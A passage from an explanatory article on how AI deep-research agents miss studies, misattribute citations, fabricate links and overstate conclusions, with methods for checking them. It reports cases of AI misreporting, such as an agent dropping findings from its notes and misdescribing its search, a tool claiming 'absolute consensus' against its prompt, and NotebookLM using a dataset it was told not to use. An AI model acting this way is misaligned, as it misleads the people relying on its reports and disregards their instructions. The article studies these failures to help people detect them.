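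Xie and colleagues also measured how many relevant studies agents leave out after finding them. They gave AI systems a collection of 140,585 articles and the research questions from 86 published meta-analyses. The top 200 results from their best search method contained 91.7% of the studies that the human reviewers had included. Three language models then wrote reports from those results, and the reports listed only 48% to 51% of the included studies. When the researchers gave one of the models, GPT-5.4, just the correct articles, it still listed only 48% of them.

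A meta-analysis has explicit rules about which studies count, so a different selection is harder to defend than in a survey, where an agent may cite different papers from a human and still choose equally well. A report that drops half the studies at random might still reach the right answer. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the omissions were random, but all the systems' conclusions pointed in the same direction as the human ones only 51% to 62% of the time.

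Omissions of this kind can make the record of a search misleading. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of AI graders, includes a doctored example in which an agent drops findings about mice from its notes and writes that the search mostly turned up something else. AI graders can miss such omissions even when researchers plant them.

### The 102-article test

To count omissions, a researcher needs to know everything the agent should have found. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had a list of the relevant articles from an earlier human review led by Schultz. It covered 102 articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Eighteen of them discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. In July and August 2026, the researchers had five AI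 tools search for the same articles using the same prompt, and ran two of the tools again after signing in to a university library.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | With library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | 7 | not tested |
| All five together | 57 | |

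Gemini's count may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. The totals also make the harm look greater than it is, since a review loses little by leaving out an article with only a passing mention. The 18 substantial articles are a fairer test, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of them.

The login results suggest access was the main obstacle, though signing in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them as bots. Paywalls were only part of the problem. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, so that agent found none of the 11 in the collection. Codex got in and found 8. The publisher Wiley has the older articles from one journal only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches titles, abstracts and keywords but not full text,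 and returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 on Google Scholar.

Recent articles were easier to find. Without controlled logins, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Controlled logins largely removed this gap for Codex but not for Claude Code, which, once logged in, found 93% of the articles from 2020 onward and 39% of those from before 2000.

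To remove search and access from the test, the researchers next gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents. Each tool first built a database with one row per article and then wrote a synthesis on ten set themes. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which. Expert A had led the human review, and expert B had not been involved in it.

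| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 79% | 77% | 40% |
| Articles cited in the synthesis, of 102 | 27 | 41 | 79 |
| Substantial articles cited, of 18 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Accuracy (expert A, expert B) | 3.7, 3.8 | 4.2, 3.7 | 4.3, 3.6 |
| Insight (expert A, expert B) | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.4, 2.3 | 4.2, 2.5 |

All three tools identified the 18 substantial articles when they built their databases, but they also classed many passing mentions as substantial. Codex then left five of the 18 out of its synthesis. Claude Code cited all 18, but it selected little, since it cited more than three-quarters of the collection.

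Both experts found the syntheses largely accurate but short on insight, and expert B called the work "just a summary without any insights". When the prompt asked where the literature agreed, all three tools overstated the agreement. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden claiming consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism puts warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tools did better at proposing future research, where Codex and Claude Code came close to the human review's suggestions.

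The prompt may explain some of the low scores for insight, because it penalised unsupported statements and contained no request for interpretation. The ranking of the tools is weak evidence of which is better, because the two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, and each tool ran only once per task, on one topic. The effect of the login is large enough to take more seriously.

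### Two selections from the same 280 papers

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, compared the reviews a model writes from different selections of papers. They had collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Claude picked the 31 it rated most relevant, and two of the researchers agreed on their own selection of 31. Only six papers were in both sets. Claude then wrote a review of about 1,500 words from each set, using the same prompt.

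The review based on Claude's selection was mainstream and politically neutral. It presented change in food systems largely through the field's dominant theory, in which innovations grow in protected niches and then spread. The review based on the researchers' selection was critical of that theory and gave much more space to power, inequality and the legacy of colonialism. The prompt had not asked for either approach. The first review listed power and the experience of poorer countries as gaps for future research, while the second showed that researchers had already studied both extensively. An official who read only the first might have paid for research that already existed.

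The review based on the researchers' selection criticised the dominant theory without ever explaining it, so that selection was not simply the right one. The comparison is also informal, because Lahlou and colleagues judged the texts themselves and published only one review per selection. Models write something different each time, so some of the contrast could be chance. Even so, someone who read only one of the reviews would have had no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

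Lahlou and colleagues use the term "bias of ignorance" for the omission of papers that nobody considered. This is harder to correct than a bad decision about a paper, because there is no decision to review. They also found that the review based on the researchers' selection left out 11 of the 31 papers supplied. One of the team spent eight hours identifying the gaps and adding the missing work.

### Selective citing among human authors

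Human authors also select which evidence to include, and an agent that learns about a field from their papers can inherit that selection. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through 242 papers. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres.

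Ten of the papers had experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, and six contradicted or weakened it. Other papers cited these ten 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive papers, although nobody had rebutted the other six. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as all four supportive papers, so personal rivalry doesn't explain the neglect. That laboratory never again cited one of its own unfavorable results.

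Review articles then spread the claim further. Greenberg counted the chains of citations that supported it, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of these chains. He calls it amplification when support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. He then simulated a literature in which papers that made the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones on his network measure.

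Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true, and he classified most of the citations himself. But other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Selective citation in scientific literature*, a study of research on the chemical bisphenol A, found that papers reporting harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on removing cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors in that network cited one another heavily but cited an article questioning the operation only twice.

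An agent that finds papers by following reference lists would probably reach Greenberg's four supportive papers and miss most of the others. It could then report a consensus that does exist in the literature, with every citation correct. The agents that Azime and colleagues tested would be particularly prone to this because they relied mostly on existing surveys.

### Finding the missing sources

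The most direct check is a second search that could find what the first one missed. The official could use a different database, different search terms and a library login. Running the same agent again would probably repeat its mistakes. To test the review, she should also look specifically for evidence against its conclusion, for instance by searching for the chatbot's name with "no effect", even though this would be a biased way to write a review.

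She can also recheck a sample of what the agent rejected, if she has a record of it. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a recheck of 50 random records that its review had left out, none of which belonged in it. But a sample that small can miss many relevant studies. If 120 of 2,000 rejected records (6%) were relevant, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

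Another check is to list, before reading the review, the papers it must include. The official may not know any, but a specialist could name five in a few minutes. If the agent's search finds only 60% of relevant papers, it has about an 8% chance of finding all five. This assumes the five are no easier to find than the rest, but specialists tend to think of famous papers first, and those are probably easier to find.

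The list of known papers used to check a search should come from outside that search. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, checked its search against the reference lists of the two closest earlier surveys and had found 95% of the relevant papers on them. It notes that this is recall relative to those lists, not to the whole literature. *Component Replacement* recovered 145 of 146 known studies, but the test was not independent because the reviewers had improved their search terms using known studies they had missed. A list drawn from the muscle-disease reviews would have omitted the papers that Greenberg found neglected.

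The agent should not see the list either. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a search by NotebookLM because it had used the public dataset of the 102 articles after they told it not to. Lahlou knew of a less popular theory that fitted their data well and, to test the search, kept it secret even from his colleagues. The search did not find the theory.

These checks reveal that something is missing, but the official needs a search log to find out why. The log should record each query, the results it returned, the pages the agent tried to open, any refusals, and what the agent noted from each page. If a trial never appears in the results, she needs different search terms. If the agent tried to open it and was refused, she needs a login. If the agent opened it and took notes, she should ask why the review doesn't mention it.

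Xiao and colleagues also use the log to estimate what all the available documents would have supported. Their method takes a predicted score for each document and corrects it using the documents the agent read and the agent's probability of selecting them. In the test with debatable claims, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 without correction. The method requires a complete list of the available documents, which the official doesn't have.

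### Estimating how many are missing

Capture-recapture estimates how many papers two searches have both missed. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. In a literature search, the papers the first search found correspond to the marked fish.

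Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found 20 of the first one's 40 papers, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant papers, its 30 papers imply a total of 60:

total = (first search × second search) / papers in common = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two searches found 50 different papers between them, so roughly 10 are missing. Webster and Kemp's more exact formulas give about a dozen missing papers, with a standard deviation of six or seven. The simple formula breaks down at the extremes, giving an infinite total if the searches share no papers and no missing papers if one search found everything the other did.

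Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the method to trials published in one diabetes journal. They compared a database search with a hand search of its issues, and estimated that there were 160 trials, two of which neither search had found. The database search missed some trials because the articles were badly indexed, and the hand search missed some because the searchers overlooked them.

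The estimate is too low when the searches tend to miss the same papers. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, of which 40 are behind a paywall neither search can get past. The searches find 40 and 30 of the 60 free papers, with 20 in common. The formula again gives 60, which is the right number of free papers, but the searches have missed 50 relevant papers, while the estimate implies only 10. When searches specialise in different parts of the literature, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

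The 102-article test shows how large the error can be. Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research found 42 and 40 of the articles. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have shared at least 25. The formula therefore gives a total of at most about 67 (42 × 40 / 25), but the true number was 102. Both tools ran on the same OpenAI model, and both had more trouble with some publishers than with others.

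With three or more searches, statisticians can try to model how the searches depend on one another, but the estimated number of missing articles then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model gave an estimate of 82 and another gave 127.

Suppose the official asks a second agent to repeat the search behind the homework review, again without a login. It finds the same three studies of exam scores, so the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3, or three studies in total, which is too low because both agents stopped at the same paywall. She then repeats the search through a university library, which returns those three studies and the two missing trials. The formula now gives five, but she no longer needs it, because she can read the trials and see that they found no effect. If she can't get a login, she can still search an index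 of abstracts, which are usually free even for subscription articles and often report the main result.

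## Citation faithfulness: whether the source says what is claimed

Even after finding the two missing trials, the official doesn't know whether the review reported its other studies correctly. A citation is faithful if the source contains what the review attributes to it. The table shows the main ways a citation can be unfaithful.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | An AI-written investment report linked to a web page that had never existed |
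| The source is off the topic | A paper cited an article as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and didn't discuss causes |
| The source is on the topic but lacks the claim | Anatomists credited a paper with a classification of heart muscles that it doesn't contain |
| The source contradicts the claim | A paper described its subjects' blood lead as below the level usually associated with poor kidney function, but in the cited study, poisoned rats still had poor kidney function after their blood lead returned to normal |
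| The source supports only part of the claim | A paper reported no association between retinol (vitamin A) in the blood and cancer, but the cited study covered only breast cancer |
| The source only repeats another source | A paper takes a figure from a review article and cites the review instead of the original trial |

The four cases in the middle of the table come from *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017). Medical researchers usually call an error major if the source is unrelated to the claim, doesn't contain it or contradicts it, and minor if the claim keeps the source's meaning. A standard example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 0.4 in the homework review is a major error even though only the decimal point is wrong, because it turns a negligible effect into a substantial one.

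Mogull counts citations of a secondary source separately, because the claim may still match the original source. These citations matter more in a research synthesis. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a synthesis has to distinguish independent evidence from repeated citation of one result.

### Citation precision and recall

The usual measures of citation quality come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. This "recall" has nothing to do with how many relevant papers a search found. Suppose one paragraph of the homework review makes four statements:

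| Statement | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils opened the chatbot three times a week | A, B | A supports this, but B is about another product |
| Feedback arrived within seconds and saved teachers an hour a week | C, D | C supports the part about speed, and D the part about teachers' time |
| Scores in secondary schools rose by 0.4 standard deviations | E | E gives 0.04 |
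| Most parents approved of the chatbot | None | |

Citations fully support the first two statements, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Citations A, C and D count as supporting, so precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. C and D each support only half of their statement, but Liu and colleagues give credit for partial support when the citations together cover the whole statement and no single citation does.

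An agent could raise its recall by attaching every source to every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. It could also reach perfect precision by citing a source for only its safest sentence, but its recall would be very low. Neither measure accounts for importance. The statement about exam scores is the only one of the four that matters much to the official's decision, but it counts the same as the one about parents.

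In early 2023, human raters applied these measures to four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some systems copied closely from web pages, which kept their citations accurate but made the answers less relevant.

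### How often human authors misquote

Researchers have checked quotations in medical journals since the 1980s. A quotation here is any claim an author attributes to a reference, even if paraphrased. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 of these studies, covering 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% are seriously wrong. The rate did not improve between 1984 and 2022, and prestigious journals did only slightly better than others. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find an error rate from 5% to 46%.

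The average error rate also depends on whether researchers divide by the number of quotations or the number of references. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and studies that reported both numbers found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. Suppose a researcher picks 100 references from a journal, checks all 156 quotations of them and finds 25 errors. The error rate per quotation is 16%, but in many studies the researchers would have divided by the 100 references and reported 25%.

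This largely explains why published estimates have fallen. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put the error rate at 25.4%. When they later recalculated it for the same 28 studies, estimating the number of quotations where a study had counted only references, they got 17.0%. Mogull made a similar correction, left out secondary citations where possible, and got 14.5%.

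The correction may go too far. In the 2025 analysis, the 22 studies whose number of quotations was estimated had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Without the correction, the 22 would have averaged about 20%, close to the rest. Some of them may have checked only one quotation per reference and needed no correction. Baethge and Jergas also think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so the true figure could be closer to one in five than one in six.

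The review excluded studies of how authors quote one particular paper, because researchers may choose a paper for such a study after noticing that people misquote it. In one such study, of citations to a hand surgery paper, 53 of 150 had major errors. The review also excluded advertisements, websites and every field except medicine. Most of the remaining studies examined reports of original research, and few examined review articles, which are the closest human equivalent of a deep research report. None of them counted claims that should have had a citation but didn't, so the human figure measures precision but not recall.

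### Fabricated links

AI systems can also cite sources that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in response to a set of research questions. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and fabricated if it didn't. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links were fabricated, and 5% to 18% failed for either reason. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "fabricated" links may have led to real pages that it never saved.

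Stale and invented dead links suggest different causes. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an outdated index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently invented.

Deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple web search. The comparison includes only two deep research agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, which is below the average for simple search. The higher combined rate therefore reflects one Google product from 2025 more than deep research in general.

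Dead links are the easiest citation fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and looks up the dead ones in the archive, and let the models correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links already flagged as dead.

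### Working links that don't support the claim

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the claim is on the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. A program then tested whether each cited link opened, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

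For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations supported the facts. An official who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would have trusted the citations far too much.

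The researchers then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the way they matched citations to claims may also have contributed to the drop. If a passage had a citation only at the end, they applied it to every uncited sentence before it. A model that wrote longer passages after more research would then fail more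 often, even if the citation was only for the last sentence.

The factual test is also strict. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the judge could not find it on the page, or if the judge was unsure. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false, or even that the sources contradicted them.

### DeepTRACE and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks each statement against all the sources an AI system listed, including those it did not cite for that statement. For every answer, one grid shows which statements cite which sources, and another shows which sources support which statements, as judged by an AI model. Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, which is the same idea as precision, and thoroughness, the share of all supporting links between sources and statements that the system cited. In the paper's example, four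 of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting links in total, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

One paper reports a test of public systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Among the deep research products, citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for YouChat, 62% for Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50% in one place and 40% in another.

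The paper also reports that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources, which is hard to reconcile with its figures for citation accuracy. Perplexity's average answer had about six citations, of which three or four were accurate, and about seven statements that the AI judge considered relevant to the question. If almost none of those statements had support, most of the accurate citations must belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions. The judge's verdicts on support also agreed only moderately with human ones, with a correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks. The accuracy figures are probably a better guide than the figures for unsupported statements.

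Of the 303 questions, 168 were about public controversies. Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided if it did not include points both for and against. By this test, between 55% (GPT-5) and 95% (Copilot) of the deep research answers were one-sided. The wording of some questions encouraged one-sided answers, for example by asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. But GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers in both directions when the researchers asked about the same debate from opposite sides. Accurate citations would not prevent this, because the problem is which points an answer includes.

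### Comparing AI systems with human authors

The human error rate of about 17% and the 23% to 61% of citations that failed Onweller and colleagues' factual test measure different things. The human studies mostly examined peer-reviewed, edited journal articles, while the AI studies examined unedited first drafts. People judged the quotations in the human-written articles, often leniently. In one of their own studies, Baethge and a colleague accepted a reference for "psychiatrists have long debated this" if it was just one example of the debate. A strict judge would have rejected that reference because it doesn't state that the debate has been long.

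A strict checker can flag several times as many citations as a lenient one. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the share of unsupported citations in the same AI-written answers ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on which automatic checker they used.

The studies also count different faults. The human rate includes some secondary citations, which the AI tests generally don't count. Jergas and Baethge excluded references that were too garbled for anyone to find the source, whereas Onweller and colleagues' test of whether links work counts a dead link against the AI system.

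A fair comparison needs the same judges to apply the same standard to human and AI writing. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) comes close. Experts graded 375 statements about human genes from Wikipedia and from articles on the same genes by the AI system WikiCrow, without knowing which source each came from. Of WikiCrow's statements, 13.5% had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. *AutoSurvey* (2024) and *SurveyX* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), two projects that generate academic surveys, used the same automatic measures of citation quality on human and AI-written surveys and found that the AI-written ones scored close to the human ones.

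These results suggest that AI systems do not inevitably cite worse than people. But all three systems were built to write from research papers, and Wikipedia's volunteers are a lower standard of comparison than people who write medical reviews. Nobody has yet shown how a commercial deep research agent using the open web compares with a human reviewer answering the same question.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

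To reduce these errors, developers need to know where they start. Hirsch and colleagues trace errors back from the orchestrator, which assembles the report, to the researcher and the searcher. Their method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. An AI judge compares the sentence with everything received by the agent that wrote it. If that agent introduced the error, the search ends. If it passed on its material correctly, the judge repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied the material.

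Suppose the searcher in the homework example correctly extracts 0.04 from the study, the researcher writes 0.4 in its notes, and the orchestrator copies 0.4 into the report with the right link. The orchestrator's sentence matches the notes, so the judge next compares the notes with what the researcher received from the searcher. The 0.4 in the notes doesn't match the searcher's 0.04, so the researcher introduced the error.

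The method sorts errors into four types:

- Hallucination: nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence. One orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them.
- Uncited input reliance: the agent used material that had no citation when it arrived. A sentence about how investment models explain their choices came from a researcher's note without a source.
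- Uncited output: the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it. An orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations it needed and lost others. A researcher cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, and added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income, a figure that came from other documents.

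Of the four error types, only hallucination means that the agent made something up. The other three leave the reader unable to check a claim that may well be true. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the errors in final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, about 11% in those from MS-Agent, and 95% in those from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the sources, and its citation recall was only 28.5%. But most of its errors were lost or incomplete citations, so its reports were probably more truthful than that score suggests.

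Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's single-document summaries had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's summaries, which combined all the documents found by one query, had errors in 62.0%. The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. An agent summarising one document also has only one source to track. Still, the contrast suggests an overseer should first check sentences that combine several studies.

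The agent with the highest error rate did not always cause the most errors in the final report. AI-Q's researcher agent made errors in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. Many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report.

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to change AI-Q. In one version they gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes, and in another they told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, a modest gain given standard errors of three to four points. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

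The tracing method is fairly reliable. In a check of 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. But the method requires a record of what every agent received and wrote, and the official has only the finished review.

### Checking the 0.4 against its source

The official can still compare a claim with the passage cited for it. The link in the citation for the 0.4 works and leads to a relevant page, so she will find the error only by checking the study's table of results.

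She could still miss it if she took a shortcut. The abstract may mention only "a small positive effect", which doesn't settle the matter. If she searches the paper for "0.4", she may find it in another row, perhaps as the difference between two groups of pupils before the study began. She needs to check that the number appears in the source, and also what it measures, for whom, and in what units.

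The before-and-after study passes the same check, so citing it improves the review's precision. Baethge and Jergas likewise note that an author in their field can quote a paper correctly and still pass on a faulty result. A review built entirely on weak studies could score 100% for both precision and recall. The two missing trials would not lower either score.

The review's final sentence, about all pupils, has no citation, so it would count as unsupported under a strict measure of recall. An agent could respond by adding a link to the study of university students, but a careful checker would reject that link because the study did not include children.

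## Inferential quality: whether the conclusion follows

The official judges a review's inferences by assuming that its sources are correct and accurately reported, then checking whether the conclusion follows. In the homework review, she accepts the reported gain of 0.4 standard deviations in secondary schools for this step, although she knows the study found 0.04. If the conclusion still does not follow, more reliable sources for the same findings would not fix the inference.

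She can do this by reading only the review, unless it leaves out a study's conditions. This takes much less time than opening 200 links.

### Common faults

The homework review widens the scope of a finding when it applies a result from university students to all pupils. This also happens in technical reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) quotes an AI-written report which stated that one family of AI models needs substantially fewer parameters and is cheaper to run. The cited evidence showed lower training costs in particular comparisons, and these models often had as many parameters as the alternatives or more.

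A conclusion can also cover the right people but lose its qualifiers. One medical abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

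Another abstract in their study reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which claims causation when the abstract reported only a correlation. Women who exercise and eat well may also have more money or better medical care, which could account for some of the difference in risk.

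Some conclusions combine separate findings in a way that nobody has tested. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report which claimed that three techniques for saving computation, used together, would keep very large AI models fast. Each technique had worked in some setting, but none of the cited sources had combined them, and each can add delays of its own. The homework review might have the same fault if one study found that the chatbot made pupils spend longer on homework, another found that pupils who spent longer got better marks, and the review concluded that the chatbot improves marks by making pupils work longer.

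Counting studies without weighting them is also a fault. Suppose three trials with 50 pupils each found a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, while a fourth with 2,000 pupils found none. A reviewer could report that three out of four trials found a gain, but the average weighted by size is only about 0.02. Counting can also hide a real effect. Suppose four trials with 250 pupils each all find a gain of 0.2. Each trial's 95% confidence interval includes zero, so a reviewer who counts statistically significant results finds none. But the combined interval excludes zero, running from about 0.08 to 0.32.

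### Three reports of one dataset

A reviewer can also overcount evidence by treating dependent sources as independent. Suppose the chatbot's maker publishes one trial as a conference paper, a journal article and a white paper, and the review cites all three. Suppose also that the trial's result is four times as probable if the chatbot works as if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

Once the trial has produced its result, the second and third papers will report that result whether or not the chatbot works, so they add no evidence. The correct ratio is therefore 4, which takes a reader from even odds to 80% confidence. Multiplying three ratios of 4 would give 64 and wrongly raise that confidence to 98%. The Cochrane Handbook accordingly treats the study as the unit of interest and tells reviewers to link its reports, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

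Counting the reports once can throw away some evidence if each report might be wrong, a point made in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Suppose three analysts separately examine the same trial data. Each reports a gain 90% of the time if the data show one and 10% of the time if they don't. As in the earlier calculation with these figures, a single report has a ratio of 2.85. The ratio for three matching reports is

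[0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³] / [0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³] = 3.98

| Treatment of the three reports | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied as if independent | 23 | 96% |
| Counted once | 2.85 | 74% |
| Combined correctly | 3.98 | 80% |

Three matching reports make it almost certain that the data show a gain. But the ratio can't exceed 4, however many analysts agree, because the data themselves support no more than that. In this example, counting the reports as one piece of evidence comes much closer to the right answer than multiplying their ratios.

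Many sources are only partly dependent. Three trials in different schools might all use an exam written by the chatbot's maker. If the trials' errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then k trials are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three trials are worth 1.5, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-generated science, shows that the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in proportion to this effective number. If one such trial typically has a ratio of 4, three would have a ratio of about 8, not 64.

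The official will rarely know the correlation, but she can ask what single mistake would make all the sources wrong, which in this case would be a biased exam. She should ask the same question when she gets a second opinion from another AI agent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that AI verifiers gave too much credit to several publications from one trial even when they could identify the link.

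### Measuring smoothing

Smoothing often combines several of these faults. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published a way to measure it. They call a conclusion from aggregated evidence smoothed if some of the evidence supports at least part of it, but the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

Their scoring system uses language models throughout and has five steps:

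1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps every hedge.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the full text of every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents address, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
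4. A model files each piece of evidence under an aspect, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or causal wording, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
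| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge's instructions rule out several of the faults above. The judge must not treat the number of items on each side as a sign of consensus, and it must count restatements of the same finding as a single item. It must also consider how strong a claim the conclusion makes, since one sound counterexample defeats "X always works" but a few failures don't count against "X can work".

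The researchers tested seven systems on 125 open-ended questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Luna and Sol are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four datasets.

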